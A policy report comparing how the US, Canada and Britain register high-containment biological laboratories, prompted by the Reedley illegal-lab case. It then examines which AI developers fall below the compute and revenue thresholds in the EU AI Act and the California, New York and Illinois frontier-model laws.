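Reedley and Las Vegas are good evidence that an illegal site can escape notice. The operators at Reedley kept thousands of vials near a high school and city hall, and the site was discovered because an officer happened to notice a hose. Nobody found either site through an inspection programme or a national register.

The Reedley warehouse, with its failing freezers, and the garage in a rented house are poor evidence about the typical unregistered laboratory. Neither was a BSL-3 laboratory or had proper containment, whereas a lawful unregistered laboratory may have filtered air, trained staff and a biosafety committee. The bad conditions at Reedley do not make it more likely that a hospital or vaccine company handles tuberculosis carelessly.

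Both sites trace back to one man's businesses, so they are closer to one case than two. That is too little evidence to estimate how common illegal laboratories are, though Fresno County's sheriff said there were "probably other labs out there".

These cases may also give a misleading picture of hidden laboratories. Harper knocked because of a building violation, and the Las Vegas cleaner noticed a foul smell. A tidy laboratory that obeyed the building code would probably have been safer than the one in Reedley, but it would have given neither of them a reason to look further.

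### Pathogens and equipment from legitimate sellers

Zhu's company obtained many of its labelled pathogens from established US laboratories, according to the House committee. Federal law did not require sellers of unlisted pathogens to check who was buying, and the committee found no sign that they had vetted the company voluntarily. By contrast, the committee noted, buyers of some cold medicines must show identification because the ingredients can be used to make methamphetamine.

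Laboratory equipment can also reach buyers without much scrutiny. In October 2026 GAO reported that HHS and the Department of Agriculture had sold 1,316 pieces of surplus laboratory equipment between 2022 and 2025, some of it to apparent resellers. Nine pieces were subject to export controls, and the departments had not told the agency that manages federal sales, according to *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota.

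GAO also tested the system by using false identities, including that of a non-profit organisation, to acquire four pieces of equipment that experts said could pose a biosecurity risk. Neither department had assessed the risk of such sales, and both generally accepted GAO's advice to assess it regularly.

Most second-hand laboratory equipment has ordinary uses, and the sales are not evidence that any buyer set up an illegal laboratory. But GAO's test showed that a buyer could use a false name, so the government could help equip an unregistered laboratory without learning who ran it or where it was.

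## Who registers every such laboratory, and what has been proposed in the United States?

Canada comes closest to registering every high-containment laboratory. Anyone there who works with a human pathogen above the lowest of four risk groups needs a government licence, whoever pays for the work. A company that studies tuberculosis with its own money needs a licence in Canada, though not in the United States. Britain requires employers to notify a regulator on a similar basis. But in both countries the duty depends on the pathogen, so neither system might cover a laboratory built to BSL-3 standards with no pathogens in it.

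A bill in the U.S. Congress would order an official evaluation of the number and location of high-containment laboratories, but it would not require any laboratory to report. Recent federal policies mostly add duties for federally funded institutions, which the government can already find.

### Canada's licence

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act was passed in 2009 and took full effect in December 2015. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *PHAC Biosecurity Program Annual Report 2018–2019*, anyone who carries out a "controlled activity" with a pathogen in Risk Group 2 or higher, or with a listed toxin, needs a Pathogen and Toxin Licence, with some exemptions. Controlled activities include possessing, storing and importing a pathogen. Risk groups rank organisms by the harm they can do to a person and to the population. *Salmonella* is in group 2, tuberculosis in group 3 and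 Ebola virus in group 4.

Canada had 1,052 active licences in 2024, according to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025). Of these, 975 were for Risk Group 2, 71 for Risk Group 3 and two for Risk Group 4. The other four were for security-sensitive agents, Canada's rough counterpart to select agents.

Companies held about half of Canada's licences. In the US, about 39 of the 230 entities on the select-agent register in 2024 (17 per cent) were companies. Canada has about an eighth of the US population, yet its government knew of 523 licences in private industry.

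Most of that difference comes from Risk Group 2, which the select-agent rules mostly don't cover. The 73 licences for groups 3 and 4 are a better guide to high containment. If the United States had as many per person, it would have about 600. The Federal Select Agent Program had approved 181 entities for BSL-3 work in 2024. The comparison is crude, because the two countries do different amounts of research and licences and entities are not quite equivalent units. But it suggests that a US licence for Risk Group 3 and above would cover hundreds of institutions rather than many thousands.

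Canadian licence holders must report any exposure to a pathogen in Risk Group 2 or higher, so Canada has the accident figures that the US lacks. The table is calculated from the 71 exposures that Tran and colleagues confirmed for 2024.

| Sector | Licences | Confirmed exposure incidents | Incidents per 1,000 licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private industry | 523 | 6 | 11.5 |
| Universities and colleges | 221 | 24 | 108.6 |
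| Hospitals | 166 | 26 | 156.6 |
| Government public health | 42 | 11 | 261.9 |
| Government animal health | 17 | 3 | 176.5 |
| Other government | 81 | 1 | 12.3 |
| Do-it-yourself biology | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The incidents affected 132 people and led to one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. If companies had reported incidents at the universities' rate, they would have reported about 57 instead of six. Companies may be more careful, do less hands-on work under each licence, or report fewer of their accidents. The overall rate has also varied, from 95 per 1,000 licences in 2018 to 38 in 2022, so a single year's figure is weak evidence about safety.

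A short list of agents would miss many of these incidents. Tran and colleagues could identify 75 pathogens and toxins involved in the 2024 incidents, and 57 of them (76 per cent) were not security-sensitive. Six incidents involved *Brucella melitensis*, one of the species that the United States removed from its select-agent list in January 2025, so a US laboratory no longer has to report such an exposure to the Federal Select Agent Program.

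### Where Canada's system falls short

Canada's incident reports have gaps too, because the duty to report does not cover accidents with primary specimens (samples taken directly from a patient) or accidents in unlicensed laboratories. Someone who sets up an illegal laboratory and never applies for a licence can go as unnoticed in Canada as in California. The licence is required only for activity with a pathogen, so the owner of an empty BSL-3 suite does not need one.

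The Public Health Agency of Canada inspects organisations to check whether they meet the conditions of their licences. In the agency's *Evaluation of the Biosecurity Program 2019-2020 to 2024-2025* (2026), its own auditors found that 99 per cent of the compliance problems the programme identified were minor and that licence holders corrected them on time.

The auditors were less satisfied with the programme's resources. New investment after the COVID-19 pandemic had brought more applications from high-risk and large-scale facilities, and the agency had relied on temporary funding to process them. It had a backlog of risk assessments for pathogens and toxins, and its case management system was at the end of its life. The framework also had few requirements for preventing theft and misuse, because officials had seen those risks as less pressing when Parliament passed the Act. The agency has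 since added security requirements for maximum-containment laboratories and is pursuing amendments to the Act.

The published evaluation leaves out some findings for security reasons, so the 99 per cent figure may be incomplete. It also describes only problems that officials found at organisations they already knew about.

### Notification and consent in Britain

In Britain an employer must notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace-safety regulator, before it first uses a pathogen from hazard groups 2, 3 or 4 at a site. The hazard groups resemble Canada's risk groups. Separate rules cover work with genetically modified organisms, and the two riskiest classes of that work need consent before they start. Work with foot-and-mouth virus and other listed animal pathogens needs a licence.

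Notification is less demanding than licensing, since for most work the employer only has to tell HSE and wait. Some diagnostic services do not have to notify HSE unless their methods grow or concentrate the pathogen. The duty covers both private and public employers, so British officials should hear of the self-funded tuberculosis company that US agencies might never notice.

A government can know about a laboratory and still fail to prevent an accident. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright in Surrey, where the government-funded Institute for Animal Health shared a site with Merial, a vaccine company. HSE's investigators concluded that live virus had probably escaped from the site's leaking drains and that vehicles had carried contaminated soil to the first farm.

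The environment and agriculture department licensed and inspected both organisations, and was also a major customer of the institute. GAO later objected to a similar conflict of interest at CDC. After an official review of Pirbright, HSE took over the inspections.

Pirbright is evidence against relying on a licence alone, but it also shows why it helps to know where laboratories are. Investigators identified the virus as a laboratory strain and could turn to Pirbright within days. Their search would have been much harder if the strain had come from an unlisted laboratory.

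### What GAO's comparison of G20 members measured

GAO's February 2026 report compared US guidance with the published documents of ten other G20 members, but this comparison doesn't show how well those members oversee their laboratories. The ten were eight countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, China, India, Japan, Mexico and South Africa) and two blocs, the European Union and the African Union. GAO identified ten key components of US practice, such as risk assessments, staff training and inventory management, and looked for comparable language in the other members' documents.

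Canada's documents matched all ten components and Japan's matched none, according to CIDRAP's *Federal report*, a summary of the results. Australia, Canada and China came closest to matching the extra US precautions for high-risk pathogens. Four members had nothing comparable on inventories, and three had nothing comparable on programmes to prevent theft and misuse.

These results describe documents, and GAO did not assess whether members implemented or enforced them, or whether their standards were strong. China's close match is therefore not evidence that Chinese laboratories follow the rules, nor is Japan's score evidence that its laboratories are unsafe.

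The comparison is also of little use for judging registration, because none of the ten components is a duty to tell the government that a laboratory exists. GAO took most of them from the BMBL, which is only advisory in the United States. A country could match every component and still not know how many BSL-3 laboratories it has, as is the case in the United States.

### No world register

No treaty requires a government to report all its high-containment laboratories to an international body. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes a biosafety manual, but countries decide how to use it. Smallpox is an exception, because only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the virus, and WHO inspects both.

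The closest thing to a world register is the annual exchange of information among members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. To reduce suspicion of one another, members agreed in 1986 to declare their maximum-containment laboratories, among other things. The commitment is political and carries no penalty. Many members send nothing in a given year, and the treaty has no inspectors to check what the others send.

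The declarations are also aimed at BSL-4 laboratories, so a government could complete its form accurately every year without counting its BSL-3 ones. An international register would face the same problem as GAO's 2007 survey of federal agencies, because governments cannot report totals they do not have.

### A US bill to evaluate laboratories and record sales

The broadest current proposal in the U.S. Congress is the *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2025* (H.R. 5747). Jim Costa, the congressman whose intervention brought the CDC to Reedley, introduced it with David Valadao in October 2025. One part of the bill deals with laboratories and the other with sales of pathogens.

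The part on laboratories would write GAO's 2009 recommendation for a single responsible body into law. The body's periodic evaluations would have to cover the number, location and physical security of high-containment laboratories.

The bill defines a high-containment laboratory as one "suitable for" procedures at BSL-3 or above. This definition is wider than any based on pathogens, because it would cover a new suite that has never held a pathogen and a laboratory built to BSL-3 standards that its owner runs at BSL-2.

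But the bill would not require owners to answer the evaluators' questions. It calls only for a study of whether a database of owners, addresses, licences and violations would be feasible. Because owners would have no duty to report, the evaluators would have to rely on existing registers, grant records, building records and owners who volunteer information. They would probably find most university laboratories and some private ones, but they could not tell how many they had missed.

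The part on sales covers pathogens in Risk Group 3 or above that are not select agents, including tuberculosis. Anyone who sells, lends or gives away such a pathogen would have to keep an electronic logbook with the recipient's name and address, the intended use and where the recipient will store the pathogen. The buyer would have to show photo identification and sign. A false entry could bring criminal penalties. The term "distributor" is broad enough to include a university that sends a tuberculosis strain to a colleague elsewhere.

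This would close a gap that the Reedley case exposed, since sellers of unlisted pathogens had no duty to check who was buying. It would not have covered every pathogen at the warehouse. HIV and tuberculosis are in Risk Group 3 on the NIH list, but chlamydia, hepatitis B and rubella, which the Fresno Bee also reported there, are in Risk Group 2.

Like the first select-agent rules, the logbook would cover transfers but not possession. A laboratory that already has tuberculosis bacteria, or grows them from a patient's sample, would not appear in it. Each distributor would have to keep its own records for three years. Health officials and police could see them, but the bill does not require anyone to combine them into a list of laboratories.

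Under a third provision, the new body would set up a team to serve as local officials' single federal contact on laboratory safety. This would help officials like those in Reedley who said CDC hung up on them.

The House referred the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce. On 11 February 2026, Costa and five other members, from both parties, asked for an immediate hearing and a committee vote, according to the Office of Rep. Jim Costa (2026). The bill was still in committee at the start of September, according to PolicySoup's tracker page, *H.R. 5747 (119th) Legislative Design*. In March 2026, Senators Catherine Cortez Masto and Jim Banks introduced the *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2026*, a Senate bill with the same stated purpose. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions.

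### Training for local officers, and two local ordinances

Costa had introduced a narrower bill in April 2025. The *Safety Training for Officers on Public Health Threats Act* (2025), H.R. 3099, would pay for local governments to train law enforcement officers to recognise health threats from building-code violations. It had reached a House subcommittee by February 2026, when the Fresno Bee reported on both bills.

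A code enforcement officer discovered the Reedley warehouse, so training more officers might uncover more improvised laboratories. But they would have no particular reason to visit a lawful BSL-3 laboratory in a well-kept building, and the bill would not create a record of such laboratories.

The city of Fresno and Fresno County have adopted ordinances to regulate private laboratories that handle infectious material. These are the only responses to Reedley described here that are already law. Their reach is small, because a city's rules stop at its boundary and a California county's ordinances generally apply only outside its incorporated cities. Reedley is an incorporated city, and the house in Las Vegas is in another state.

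Local rules may still be useful because city and county officials issue building permits and inspect premises. But if only some counties register laboratories, an operator who wants to avoid attention can move to one that doesn't. Zhu's company had moved from Fresno to Reedley before Harper found it. Nathan Magsig, a county supervisor, told the Fresno Bee that the case proved the need for federal oversight.

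### The executive order on research without federal funds

In May 2025, the Trump White House issued an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It mainly concerned dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible and could have serious consequences for society. Section 5 ordered officials to develop and implement a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" such research when it receives no federal funding.

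The strategy was also to cover other life-science research with potentially serious consequences. If officials lacked the legal powers to carry it out, they had to send the president a legislative proposal. Both were due within 180 days, by 1 November 2025.

The order could have led to a national register, because officials would find it hard to track private research without knowing where it happens. But more than eight months after the deadline, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) still treated the matter as future work. The policy, dated 20 July 2026, says in a footnote that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research at all US entities would require new legislation, and that a working group will explore laws and other measures to manage the risks, including those of privately funded research.

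### What the 2026 policy requires

The July policy applies to institutions that receive federal funds for life-science research. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires an independent review before the government funds research that might fall into that category. It replaces the 2024 policy, which relied partly on lists of pathogens, and instead defines such research by what an experiment could do.

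Its most relevant provision covers privately funded research at these institutions. A university or company with a federal life-science grant must check all its life-science research, whoever pays for it. It must also send its main funding agency an annual report on any research funded by other sources that is or might be dangerous gain-of-function research. The agencies include this information in their own annual reports to the White House.

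This would reveal some experiments that the government did not know about. An institution that breaks the rules could lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years. The independent reviewers may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work does not raise these concerns.

However, the policy would reveal few laboratories. A grant holder would have to report a privately funded experiment that might make tuberculosis resistant to treatment, but not the BSL-3 laboratory where staff test ordinary samples. An institution with no federal life-science funding has no duty under the policy. The U.S. Government text "strongly encouraged" such institutions to adopt equivalent oversight and warned that failing to do so might affect their eligibility for federal money later, which matters little to a company that never intends to apply.

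The order had also called for a public source of information on the research that institutions report. Under the policy, agencies will treat reports on privately funded research as proprietary business information where appropriate. This protects companies' secrets, but people who live near a laboratory may learn nothing from the reports.

The administration released the policy on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November and that experts feared the funding ban would weaken preparation for outbreaks. Agencies have until January 2027 to complete some of the steps, including adding new terms to grants and contracts. The existing suspension of federal funding stays in force until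 the agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review system.

### NIH's draft policy on all biohazards

On 19 August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the *NIH Guidelines*, which cover only genetic material that scientists have recombined or synthesised. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) covers laboratory research with any bacterium, virus, fungus or parasite that causes disease in people, as well as toxins and most genetically modified organisms.

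The draft would apply to all research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH funding, whatever the funding is for. That would be a real change for a university that studies unmodified tuberculosis.

The draft would not apply to a company or private institute that receives no NIH money. NIH asked for ideas on how to encourage these institutions to comply voluntarily, which suggests that it did not expect to compel them. The draft covers only research, so it would also leave out a laboratory that only tests patients' samples.

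The draft NIH policy could improve the figures on accidents. It would add requirements for incident reports and create a centre to analyse them, according to *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, a summary by the research-training organisation CITI Program. If NIH published totals, the United States would have something closer to Canada's surveillance system, though only for institutions with NIH funding.

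NIH is accepting comments until 19 October 2026. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so no laboratory will have to follow it before spring 2027.

### Which laboratories each measure would reveal

The table applies the measures to four imaginary US laboratories. All four are outside the select-agent register, and only the last is illegal. For comparison, the first row assumes the United States had adopted Canada's licence.

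| Measure | University studying tuberculosis with NIH funds | Company studying tuberculosis with its own money | Empty BSL-3 suite | Improvised site with Risk Group 2 pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence on Canada's model | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the operator applies |
| H.R. 5747, evaluation | Probably | If evaluators find it | If evaluators find it | No |
| H.R. 5747, logbook | If it acquires a strain from someone else | If it acquires a strain from someone else | No | No |
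| H.R. 3099 | No | No | No | If an officer notices a violation |
| July 2026 policy | Only certain experiments | No | No | No |
| NIH draft | Yes | No | No | No |

The policies most likely to take effect would add most to what the government knows about the university, which was already the easiest of the four to find. Only the evaluation in H.R. 5747 is meant to find empty suites. A licence based on pathogens would cover the improvised site, which a register of BSL-3 buildings would miss. To find out about all four laboratories, a country would need to ask about both buildings and pathogens, and it would still depend on inspectors or tips to find operators who lie.

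In 2024 the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could create a single federal law or management system for biosafety and biosecurity. This option is the closest to Canada's Act, but none of the measures in the table would create such a law or system.

### Objections to registering every laboratory

Registration could burden hospitals and public health laboratories. They test for dangerous pathogens because their patients may be infected, and they need to start testing quickly in an outbreak. CDC gave this as a reason not to make SARS-CoV-2 a select agent. In Canada, hospitals and government public health laboratories held 208 licences in 2024, a fifth of the total.

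The burden of registration depends on the risk level at which it begins. Of Canada's licences, 93 per cent were for Risk Group 2, which includes many organisms that hospitals handle every day. A US register that began at BSL-3 would leave out laboratories that work only at BSL-2. It could also keep the present exemption for diagnostic laboratories.

Critics can also point out that inspectors are scarce. In 2008 each CDC inspector had about three times as many registered BSL-3 laboratories to cover as in 2004, and Canada's licensing programme has needed temporary funding to keep up. If the United States added hundreds of laboratories to its inspection schedule without more staff, inspectors would have less time for the laboratories that hold anthrax or Ebola virus.

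This is a strong argument against licensing every laboratory on the select-agent model, but a much weaker one against a register. Suppose, with invented figures, that the country has 3,000 high-containment laboratories. If officials spent an hour a year on each one's entry, the register would take 3,000 hours a year, or fewer than two full-time staff. Inspecting each laboratory every three years, at 80 hours a visit, would take 80,000 hours a year, or about 47 full-time inspectors. Owners would save time too, since a short annual form takes less work than preparing for an inspection.

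A register of laboratories, like a public map of them, could help a thief. Keeping it confidential would reduce this risk but not remove it, because officials can leak information and outsiders can break into databases. The government already accepts a similar risk with the select-agent database, which records who has the most dangerous pathogens and where. A register of other laboratories could list only an owner, an address, a biosafety level and an emergency contact for each.

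H.R. 5747 offers a model for confidentiality. The logbooks it would require would be exempt from public information requests, and officials could use them only to enforce the law or to protect public health or national security. A government can still publish useful totals, as Canada does when it reports the number of licences by sector and risk group without disclosing each laboratory's location.

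A confidential register would give the government a list of lawful laboratories to contact in an outbreak and a basis for deciding which ones to inspect. It would also make an undeclared laboratory a violation in itself, so officials who found one could act without first identifying what was in its freezers. Registration alone would not make any laboratory safer. Without inspections, some owners might describe a BSL-3 suite as BSL-2 or not respond at all, and officials would need penalties and occasional checks to catch them.

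## Which AI developers fall below the thresholds in today's laws?

Most AI developers fall below the thresholds. In California, New York and Illinois, the fullest duties apply only to a company that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, with no revenue test. A university group, a start-up with little income or a company that adapts someone else's model will usually have few or none of these duties.

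No EU or US law in force requires a developer to get government permission before training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models. The laws instead require developers to notify a regulator, publish safety information or, in Illinois from 2028, hire an independent auditor. China makes companies file public generative AI services with its internet regulator, but that requirement governs release rather than training.

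### What the four laws require

All four laws use training compute in their thresholds. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The state figure of 10²⁶ FLOP matches the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The three state laws share most of their wording. California's SB 53 came first (unofficial copy in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to match, through *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

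| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Official list |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents | The Commission must publish a list of models |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency report at release; incident reports within 15 days; above the revenue line, a published safety framework | None |
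| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; above the revenue line, a disclosure statement | A state office must publish a list of large developers |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 | The state emergency management agency receives disclosure statements |

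The EU compute figure creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider above it can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that California's transparency reports go to the public, while the comparable EU disclosures go to regulators.

New York and Illinois come closest to having, for AI developers, the kind of register that the United States lacks for laboratories. From January, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. In the sense used for laboratories, this is registration rather than licensing, because the developer files the statement and pays a share of the running costs, and neither law makes the statement conditional on an official judging the model safe.

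The statement must give the developer's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The laws do not require it to list the developer's models, compute or training sites, though New York's office can ask for more. An earlier version of the Illinois bill would have had the agency publish a list of those who filed, as New York will.

New York has opened its registration portal, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must use it, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A company that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Over a year that is $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the lowest annual revenue at which a company must register.

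Developers are included in these registers because of their size, whereas laboratories are included in the select-agent register because of what they possess. Most of the AI companies on the New York list will be ones that officials could have named already.

### Federal law and the White House accord

The federal government has no equivalent law. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes in *United States*, a summary of the rules, that it has largely favoured voluntary safeguards. The best known is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists its six corporate signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it includes no small developer.

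In practice the government may exert more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. It also describes a proposed licence for releasing advanced models, in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as "in effect formalizing" the administration's current approach. That description is a newsletter's remark about release, not a finding about the law, but it suggests that the largest developers may already seek approval before they launch a model.

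Congress could still override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An executive order that December set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts to override state laws as of late November 2026 were that order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

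The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred states from placing new duties on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would preserve state laws more protective than the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not make smaller developers visible to regulators.

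Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The new Congress that meets in January will have Democratic majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

The proposed Ban Superintelligence Act would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and require laboratories to get its permission to work on "advanced" AI, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The department would decide what counts as advanced and could move the threshold as the technology changed.

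### Large models, small revenue

A developer that crosses 10²⁶ operations but earns less than $500 million has some duties. In California, it must publish a report when it releases a model, with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

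A smaller developer does not have to write a safety framework or publish a risk assessment. In New York it does not have to register either. If it ignored its duties there, it would not face the fines of up to $3 million for breaking the transparency and reporting rules, because those fines apply only to large developers.

Revenue is also a poor measure of what a developer can do. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a very large model and have nothing to sell. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would also cover a developer of very large models that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. That would include the well-funded start-up but not a developer with both low revenue and low research spending.

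### Who has no duties, or almost none

The state laws require nothing of developers who stay below 10²⁶ operations. California and Illinois encourage developers to report critical safety incidents that involve smaller models, but do not require it. The California legislature deliberately left smaller developers out to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In the same findings, it accepted that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that it might then need to pass another law.

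The EU requires more of these developers. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, although open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. If the model was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the company doesn't have to notify the Commission unless the model meets the test for systemic risk in some other way.

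Specialised models fall outside the state laws at any size. Under those laws, a frontier model must be a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data and designed for general use. A model trained only on biological data would probably not qualify, however much compute its training used. The Biden order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

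Companies that fine-tune existing models, meaning they train them further, are a harder case. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The original developer used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train it, and the company adds 10²⁴. California and New York count both the original training and the fine-tuning, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But they define a frontier developer by the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", and this company has used only 10²⁴ operations. It probably has no duties, although the wording leaves room for argument.

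The EU has a clearer rule. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The company in this example would have to use more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times what it used.

Distillation can also keep a developer below the compute thresholds. The developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, so that the small model acquires some of the larger one's abilities. The state definitions count the compute used to train and later modify the small model, but they don't mention the compute used to train the larger model or produce its answers.

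The laws treat a model used only inside the company differently depending on who owns it. California's transparency report is due when a developer makes a model available to someone else, so a developer with less than $500 million in revenue could use a frontier model internally and publish nothing. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. In New York and Illinois, a large developer must file its disclosure statement before it develops a model, whether or not it plans a release. The EU also requires notice early, once the provider has reached the threshold or knows that it will.

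Both small and large frontier developers must report incidents involving internal use, but the definition of an incident is narrow. A developer must report the theft of a model's parameters as unauthorised access only if it results in death or injury. A laboratory with select agents must report any theft immediately, even if no one has been hurt.

The New York law also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI. New York and Illinois define "person" to cover individuals, companies and other non-governmental bodies, which seems to leave out a model that a government agency trains for itself.

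### How many models are above the lines

By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, had identified more than 30 publicly announced models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It had to estimate the compute for many of them because developers often don't disclose it. There were fewer developers than models, since several had trained more than one.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ operations and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, both 90 per cent intervals. These ranges are wide, and they extrapolate from trends in investment and the size of training runs, which may not continue. They also include models whose developers may earn too little to have the fuller duties in the US, or may never operate in a place with such a law.

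A fixed threshold will therefore probably cover more models each year. Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. This keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but the threshold rises as the largest training runs grow, so a model of a given ability would drop out of coverage sooner.

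### How fast capability moves below a fixed line

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. A capability that takes more than 10²⁶ operations today may take fewer in a year or two, and a developer could then build it without crossing the legal threshold. Better training methods therefore narrow an AI law's coverage without anyone changing the law. Some laboratories could also continue the same work unregistered after *Brucella* came off the select-agent list, but only because officials decided to remove it.

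Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. If it takes *C* operations today, then after *t* years it will take:

*C* ÷ *r*ᵗ

The compute needed falls tenfold in 1 ÷ log₁₀ *r* years. The table shows this time at three rates, and its last column gives the compute needed two years from now for a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after two years |
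|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 3.9 × 10²³ |

At the two faster rates, a capability that today requires a model at the state threshold would, within two years, require only a model well below the EU threshold. At the slowest rate, it would require a model slightly above the EU threshold.

The 3-fold rate is close to the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The 95 per cent interval ran from five to 14 months, so a tenfold fall could take between 1.4 and 3.9 years. The 6-fold rate is a little above the fastest rate in that interval. The 16-fold rate is far above it and is best read as a case in which progress has sped up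 a great deal since 2023.

Small developers may also gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the improvement came from methods that help most at large scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. It concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than researchers had assumed. If so, a developer with a thousandth of the compute may not follow the curve in the table.

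However, the calculation leaves out some ways to get more from a small budget. A developer could start from an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch. Developers can also often improve a model's answers by running it for longer on each problem, and the compute this uses doesn't count towards a training threshold.

How much this matters depends on which models are dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous at some absolute level of ability, such as being able to give expert help with a weapon, a fixed threshold will eventually miss dangerous models. If the main danger comes from models more capable than any that defenders have studied, a high threshold may continue to work, because frontier developers will still be above it. The state laws are written mostly for the second case, although their definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons,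 which fits the first.

California has a partial remedy. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether someone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. This matters because a developer usually knows its own training compute, while outsiders can only estimate it. But the department can only make recommendations, and the law directs it to keep the definitions aimed at frontier models and "well-resourced" developers, so the thresholds could change without ever covering small developers.

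### How far open-weight models lag behind

For a developer that starts from an open-weight model, the useful measure is how long such models take to match the best closed models, which their owners keep on their own servers. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. That estimate is more than a year old, and the gap may have changed since. Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's abilities if its developer trained it with those tests in mind.

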